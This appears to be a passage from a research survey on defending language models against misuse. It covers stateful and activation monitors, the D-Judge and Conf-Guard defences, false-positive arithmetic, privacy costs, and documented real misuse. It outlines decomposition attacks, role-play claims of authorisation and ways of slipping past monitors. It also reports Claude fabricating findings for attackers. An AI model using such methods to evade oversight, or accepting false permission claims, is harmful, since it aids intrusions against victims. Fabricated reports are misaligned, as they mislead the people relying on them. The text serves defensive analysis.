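Whether an early flag counts as a failure depends on what the provider does with it. A provider that only wants to stop the robot can act on the battery question, but one that wants to ban the account needs stronger evidence. An early flag on a real attacker may also mean that the monitor is reacting to the subject instead of the conduct, although the limit on false positives restricts how often this can happen on the benchmark's harmless transcripts.

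The attacks were easier to detect than the three robot questions would be. A monitor that judged one message at a time reached an AUC of 0.90 (first row of the table), so many individual steps must have contained clues. Each attack also took place within one conversation, and one model wrote every agent's messages. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about detecting questions from unconnected sessions.

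How early a monitor can catch misuse also depends on its speed, and running a second language model at every step of an agent's work is slow and expensive. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the activations of Reflection's model Beam. The classifier carries information forward from one token to the next, so its output can reflect earlier text. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts, it detected 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text. Running the classifier on an extra processor reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6%. Each harmful segment in this test contained a harmful request or harmful help, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle an attack made entirely of harmless-looking segments.

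### Misleading the attacker's judge

Many automated attacks use a judge model to score each answer, then base the next prompt on the score. In *D-Judge* (June 2026), Gong, Wei and colleagues try to corrupt that feedback.

D-Judge rewrites every answer before the user receives it. The rewriter, a small language model, keeps the meaning but chooses words that make judge models rate the answer as more harmful. A separate check tests whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, and if they don't, the rewriter produces another version. If the attacker's judge then gives a harmless answer a high harm score, the attacking program may pursue a useless line of attack or stop because it appears to have succeeded.

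Gong and colleagues tested five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o with 159 harmful goals. They measured success on the original answers so that the rewriting could not distort the count. D-Judge reduced the attacks' average success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%, while the best conventional filter reduced it to 40.4%. D-Judge also roughly halved the success of PAIR and TAP, two attacks that use scores to choose between wordings.

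Some of this protection comes from attacks stopping too soon. When the researchers made the strongest attack continue after its judge gave the top score, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, still far below the 73.0% without a defence. A person who wanted a robot design would probably also notice that the answer didn't contain one and keep trying.

D-Judge depends on the attacker using live feedback from the defended model, so Gong and colleagues say it is unlikely to work against prompts prepared elsewhere. It should also have little effect on static decomposition, where the attacker chooses the questions in advance. Adaptive decomposition uses feedback, but much of that feedback is the content of the answers, such as the battery's weight, which D-Judge is designed to preserve. D-Judge might still cause a tree search to continue the wrong branch, but Gong and colleagues didn't test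 this.

Honest users also receive the rewritten answers. Average scores on a test of general conversation fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, with larger drops in writing and the humanities. A judge model graded that test, so D-Judge may have distorted the scores. D-Judge made almost no difference on a test that uses fixed rules to check whether answers follow instructions. At the reported speed and average number of attempts, rewriting would add about two and a half seconds to a 300-token answer.

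### A guarantee for conversations

None of these experiments guarantees how many future attacks a defence will stop. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026), published in November, provides such a guarantee for attacks within one conversation. Its system scores the conversation's safety at each turn and ends the conversation when the score falls to a threshold. The score can come from an existing filter, and the guarantee comes from how the developer sets the threshold.

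The developer collects malicious conversations and marks where the model first gives an unsafe answer. With n conversations and a target share γ, the threshold has to halt at least this share of them in time:

required share = γ × (n + 1) / n

For example, with 60 conversations and a target of 90%, the required share is 91.5%, or 55 conversations. The developer chooses the least strict threshold that halts 55 of the 60 before the unsafe answer reaches the user.

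Suppose a new malicious conversation comes from the same source as the 60, and all 61 are ranked by how strict a threshold each one requires. The new conversation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that the chosen threshold is strict enough for it is at least 55 in 61, or 90.2%.

The proof requires the calibration conversations and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This condition would hold if red teams were hired at random from a fixed pool, but not if an attacker invented a new method. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the promised rate held in most cases but not all. The guarantee is also an average over attacks, so a rare kind of attack could succeed far more than 10% of the time.

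The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that ended every conversation immediately would meet it. The system's usefulness depends on how well the score separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. In one test with an automated attacker, 3.4% of attacks succeeded when the system wrongly ended 5% of harmless conversations. With prompts written by human red-teamers, 47.2% succeeded at the same rate of false alarms. In both tests, the researchers had set up the target model to comply easily.

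Conf-Guard is poorly suited to decomposition attacks, because calibration requires someone to mark the turn where the model's answer becomes unsafe. Each answer about batteries, motors or sensors may be safe on its own. A developer could try applying the method to an account's whole history, but would first have to decide at which answer the user had learned too much.

### Ninety attackers among 10,089 flagged users

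A monitor that performs well in a test can still flag mostly innocent users, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's million users are attackers, and its monitor detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and 9,999 innocent users.

| Users | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

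Fewer than 1% of flagged users are harmful. For half of them to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless user in 11,000. At the 10% rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed in their benchmark, the monitor would flag almost 100,000 harmless users.

False alarms also accumulate over a user's history. If a provider suspended every account after one flag, a filter that wrongly flags only 0.05% of exchanges would give a harmless user with 400 exchanges an 18% chance of suspension, assuming errors are independent. A stateful monitor therefore needs a low false-positive rate per user as well as per query.

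A second check can reduce false alarms to a manageable number. Suppose it confirms 90% of the harmful users and clears 99% of the innocent ones. About 81 harmful and 100 innocent users remain, so nearly half of the final group is harmful. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both rely on a resemblance between a cyclist's questions and a robot builder's, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

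### Human review, privacy and honest researchers

If a person does the second check and takes ten minutes per case, reviewing 10,089 users takes about 1,700 hours. Pramod and colleagues point out that review capacity determines how sensitive a monitor can be. Their tests also suggest that reviewers would waste some of this time. In one set of transcripts, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have begun to do harm, yet most monitor models still flagged between 28% and 48% of them.

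A provider can avoid some reviews by making the consequences of a flag milder. Sending the next few questions to a more careful classifier harms an innocent user much less than closing the account, so the provider can tolerate more errors.

Every stateful monitor also needs records of what people have asked. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance of users, and Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access and auditing as unsolved problems for their own defence. A provider that keeps records longer can connect questions asked further apart, but it also exposes more private material, such as questions about illnesses, debts and marriages, to its staff and to anyone who steals the data. A reviewer looking for a hidden harmful goal may have to read all of this material.

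Linking accounts raises further problems. Brown and colleagues suggest that stronger checks of identity or payment details would make stateful monitoring more useful, but they would also make anonymous use harder. Several people may also share one account. If a hobby shop runs its chatbot through a single account, one customer may ask about batteries, another about motors and a third about sensors. A monitor could wrongly treat their questions as coming from one person building a robot. Providers also can't normally see what a user has asked a competitor.

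More context can make honest specialists look more suspicious. If only a few licensed engineers were allowed to build robots, they would ask the same questions about batteries, torque and sensors as an unlicensed builder. A monitor that combined those questions would detect a robot project in both cases and wrongly flag the engineer. Alfano and colleagues note the same difficulty in computer security, where help with defending a system can also help someone attack it. A longer history can't distinguish between two people who ask the same things for different reasons. The provider needs other evidence, such as proof of employment, which again means collecting personal information.

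### Removing knowledge from training

A developer can avoid much of this surveillance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A model that hasn't learned how a robot's parts fit together can't provide that information, however many accounts a person uses. The protection also remains when people download the model's weights and run it outside the provider's monitoring.

Decomposition makes it hard to decide what to remove, because models can partly reconstruct missing instructions from separate facts, as Liao and colleagues' small models did. To keep a model from helping with robots, a developer might have to remove facts about batteries, motors and sensors, and the cyclist would lose answers that depend on those facts too.

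## Observations of real misuse

The attackers in these experiments were researchers or their programs, and most tried one method at a time against a chosen model. Companies and government agencies have also published accounts of real attackers, mostly about computer crime. Some of these attackers split up their work, and in the best-documented cases they also told the model a simple lie about who they were. Others avoided well-guarded models.

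### An espionage campaign in September 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known real case of decomposition. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it describes as Chinese state-sponsored, using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Claude Code is a tool that lets Claude run commands and operate other software. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

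The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate by itself, and the instances lacked the wider context. The software tracked progress, collected results from several sessions and adapted later requests to earlier findings. This is a form of adaptive decomposition, although much of the feedback came from the victims' networks rather than from Claude's own knowledge.

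Splitting the work into small tasks was not enough to get Claude to do it. Anthropic writes that "the key was role-play", in which the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security companies and convinced Claude that it was helping to test defences. They seem to have needed this story because, unlike the robot builder's question about batteries, trying out stolen passwords or adding a hidden account to somebody else's system looks suspicious however small the task is, unless the owner has agreed to it.

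Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, a rate no human operator could match. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. The case shows that a provider can catch decomposition when the work takes a great many requests. It is weak evidence that a provider could catch an attacker who needs only five answers, because five questions create no unusual traffic.

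Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic published no prompts, victims' names or technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own records. It estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and cites request volumes and timing as evidence, but doesn't show the calculation. It also doesn't say when the campaign began, so nobody else can work out how long the attackers operated before they were first detected. It is also unclear how much of the division into tasks Claude planned itself. If Claude did plan it, at least one instance had more of the plan than the target model has in a typical decomposition experiment, which would have made the false story even more important.

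Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. An experiment that counted only refusals would have missed this extra work, which affects how much the model helps attackers.

### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

The logs that Convective's article describes came from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, all of which people use for programming. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, reports no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. A claim of permission was usually enough. Many attackers said that they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

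One operator wanted to email tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for his website. He replied that they had been members years earlier. The model accepted this and suggested an innocent reason why the lists carried other companies' names, although elsewhere in the project he had described those lists as other companies' audiences. The model helped despite contrary evidence in the record, as did the target in the version of Wei and colleagues' experiment where it had the earlier turns.

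In another case, a man with little knowledge of programming said that he wanted to test his home network against floods of traffic. The model wrote the basic tool before his questions made it clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 other devices. It then objected repeatedly, which made the tool difficult to repair and improve. A study that recorded only whether the model ever refused would have counted this as a partial success for the guardrail, although the attacker already had the basic tool he first asked for.

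Cisco Talos also lists task-splitting among the methods that worked. Its clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions without supervision. Hephaestus split the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, so that no agent had the whole objective, and it described the tasks in neutral words. The researchers found successful intrusions, mainly in Southeast Asia, and hardly any sign of refusals. They credit the splitting, but the neutral wording may have contributed, and they can't separate the two effects using logs as they could in an experiment. Because the procedures were written beforehand, Hephaestus looks closer to static decomposition than the espionage software does.

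Press reports on the same logs emphasize different methods. Convective's article stresses claims of permission, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* puts decomposition first. Convective's emphasis is closer to Cisco Talos' own account. But the researchers describe the size of their collection only as "significant" and report no counts for each method, so "most of the time" is an informed impression rather than a measured share.

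The researchers' claim that guardrails accomplished little when they engaged is also somewhat stronger than their examples support. In some conversations, the model declined to build a form for stealing passwords, or refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In others, it did similar work once the user claimed ownership. Some users claimed to be doing authorised testing, and the model was right to help them if that was true, but the researchers couldn't determine whether it was.

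The well-resourced state group behind the espionage campaign and the man in the logs, who could barely program, both relied on unverified claims that they were authorised. Experiments on pure decomposition don't include such claims. Kothamasu and colleagues' agents occasionally refused a step, and a plausible excuse might have prevented some of those refusals. Real attackers who mix methods could therefore do better than the experiments imply, though each false claim also gives a monitor something to detect.

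### Fraud made of ordinary requests

Some misuse consists of ordinary tasks, so the requests look harmless. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to apply for remote jobs under false identities. OpenAI could not determine where the users were, but their behaviour resembled schemes that others have linked to North Korea. They asked for résumés matched to job advertisements, answers to application questions and help with coding assignments, all of which honest applicants also ask for.

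A few requests were more revealing, such as how to make a company laptop appear to be in another country or how to avoid its security software. Even these resemble requests that ordinary users make. The group also asked for a program that keeps a computer awake, which is useful to anyone running a long download.

This case is decomposition only in a loose sense, because OpenAI gives no sign that anyone split the work to avoid a refusal. Applying for a job involves many small writing tasks. A model trained to resist jailbreaks would have no reason to refuse most of them, since a single résumé doesn't show that the applicant is invented.

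OpenAI doesn't explain how it found these accounts. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it says that it looks for patterns in how attackers behave, to avoid disrupting ordinary users. Here the pattern could have been one account producing detailed résumés for many different people in an automated loop. The attackers' wide use of ChatGPT helped the investigators by exposing almost every stage of the scheme. Someone who had asked for only one résumé would have been much harder to tell from an honest applicant. OpenAI also couldn't assess whether the fraud succeeded, so this case doesn't show what the attackers gained.

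### Open models and resold access

An attacker who can do the work with an unguarded model doesn't need a jailbreak. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. As Martin (2026) describes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combined software originally made for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which programs send requests to a model.)

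An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer is out of reach of any provider's filters and account monitoring. Only the model's trained refusals remain, and these may be weak. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), an analyst from the security company CrowdStrike says that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome. If everything else failed, attackers could start a new session and try again, which worked well enough for many of them.

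A buyer of resold access may still need a jailbreak, because the model's guardrails still apply. But resold access makes monitoring harder, because a reseller may pass many customers' requests through one account or spread one customer's requests over several. Stolen access creates a similar problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stateful monitor that judged the account as a whole would have mixed the attackers' requests with the company's own.

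Neither route would be attractive if the work needed the strongest available model. The NCSC found that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. For such work, jailbreaking a better model may help little, as it did for the better-equipped attackers in Brown and colleagues' experiment. This doesn't apply to subjects where guarded models are much more capable than open ones.

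The NCSC's account seems to conflict with the logs Cisco Talos collected. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that attackers in those logs mostly used closed models. The difference may come from how each body gets its evidence. Talos collected its logs from programs that people mostly use with closed models, so it was bound to find many cases involving closed models. The NCSC hears from organisations that have been attacked, whichever model the attacker used, but victims rarely have the attacker's prompts. Its account is therefore better evidence that many attackers do without a jailbreak than of how the others got past a model's guardrails.

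### Misuse that nobody detects

All these reports describe attackers who were caught or left records behind, and providers can describe only the misuse they notice. Axios notes that the hackers had exposed their logs by accident, so the reports probably overrepresent careless attackers.

Suppose 100 people reword a forbidden request for a robot design, and 1,000 others use decomposition, asking separate questions about batteries, motors and sensors. If the provider catches half of the first group and one in 1,000 of the second, it will report 50 rewording attacks and one decomposition attack. It would report the same numbers if only two people had used decomposition and it had caught one of them. Readers of the published figures couldn't tell whether two people or 1,000 had used decomposition.

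*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed attacks by users of Claude. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the analysis covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year, and 67.3% of them had used AI to develop tools for attacks. The share among all attackers could be much lower, because a request for malware gives a provider an obvious reason to ban an account.

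Providers also skew the picture when they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 account "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Published cases therefore overrepresent attackers who did something new, as well as noisy or careless attackers, who are easier to detect. The two biases don't cancel out, because a provider can't publish a quiet attack it never detected, however novel it was.

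This also makes it hard to judge the newest safeguards from such reports. The same account covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes only one case of misuse of Fable- or Mythos-class models, in which someone illicitly used a model's outputs to train another. The models' safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 only came out in June, and the account would not include an attacker who successfully hid a goal in ordinary questions.

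In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Schneier (2025) predicted that attackers would run their own models within a year and that providers would no longer be able to observe them. The NCSC's account suggests this has partly happened, although the other cases show that attackers still use models with guardrails.

A provider could estimate how many attacks it misses by planting test attacks in its own traffic. If red-teamers ran 200 decomposition attacks and the monitors found ten, the detection rate would be about 5%, and each real attack found would imply roughly 20 in total. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how closely the planted attacks resembled real ones, which is difficult to establish when most real attacks are unknown.

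### No documented tree search

No public threat report appears to document real attackers using automated tree search, which compares several lines of questioning and drops the weaker ones, against a model's guardrails. The espionage software adapted its requests to what it found, but Anthropic doesn't describe it as searching this way. Starting a new session after a refusal isn't tree search either, because it only repeats the attempt.

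Anthropic's September 2026 account describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected. This is the closest case to an automated search for jailbreaks, though it targeted a different kind of defence. At least one group can therefore run an automated cycle of attempts and feedback, and could presumably use a similar cycle against a chatbot.

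How much we can infer from the absence of reports depends on what attackers would be searching over. A search over wordings, such as TAP, normally collects many refusals, which providers would have a good chance of noticing, though they might not publish what they found. A search over harmless-looking questions could pass for ordinary conversations, so the absence of reports is much weaker evidence that nobody has tried it.

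Attackers may also have had little reason to build elaborate jailbreaks. In the logs, a plain claim of permission often worked. When one group's attempts to get a model to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram failed, the group switched to a model without refusals, which did the work, instead of building a more elaborate jailbreak.
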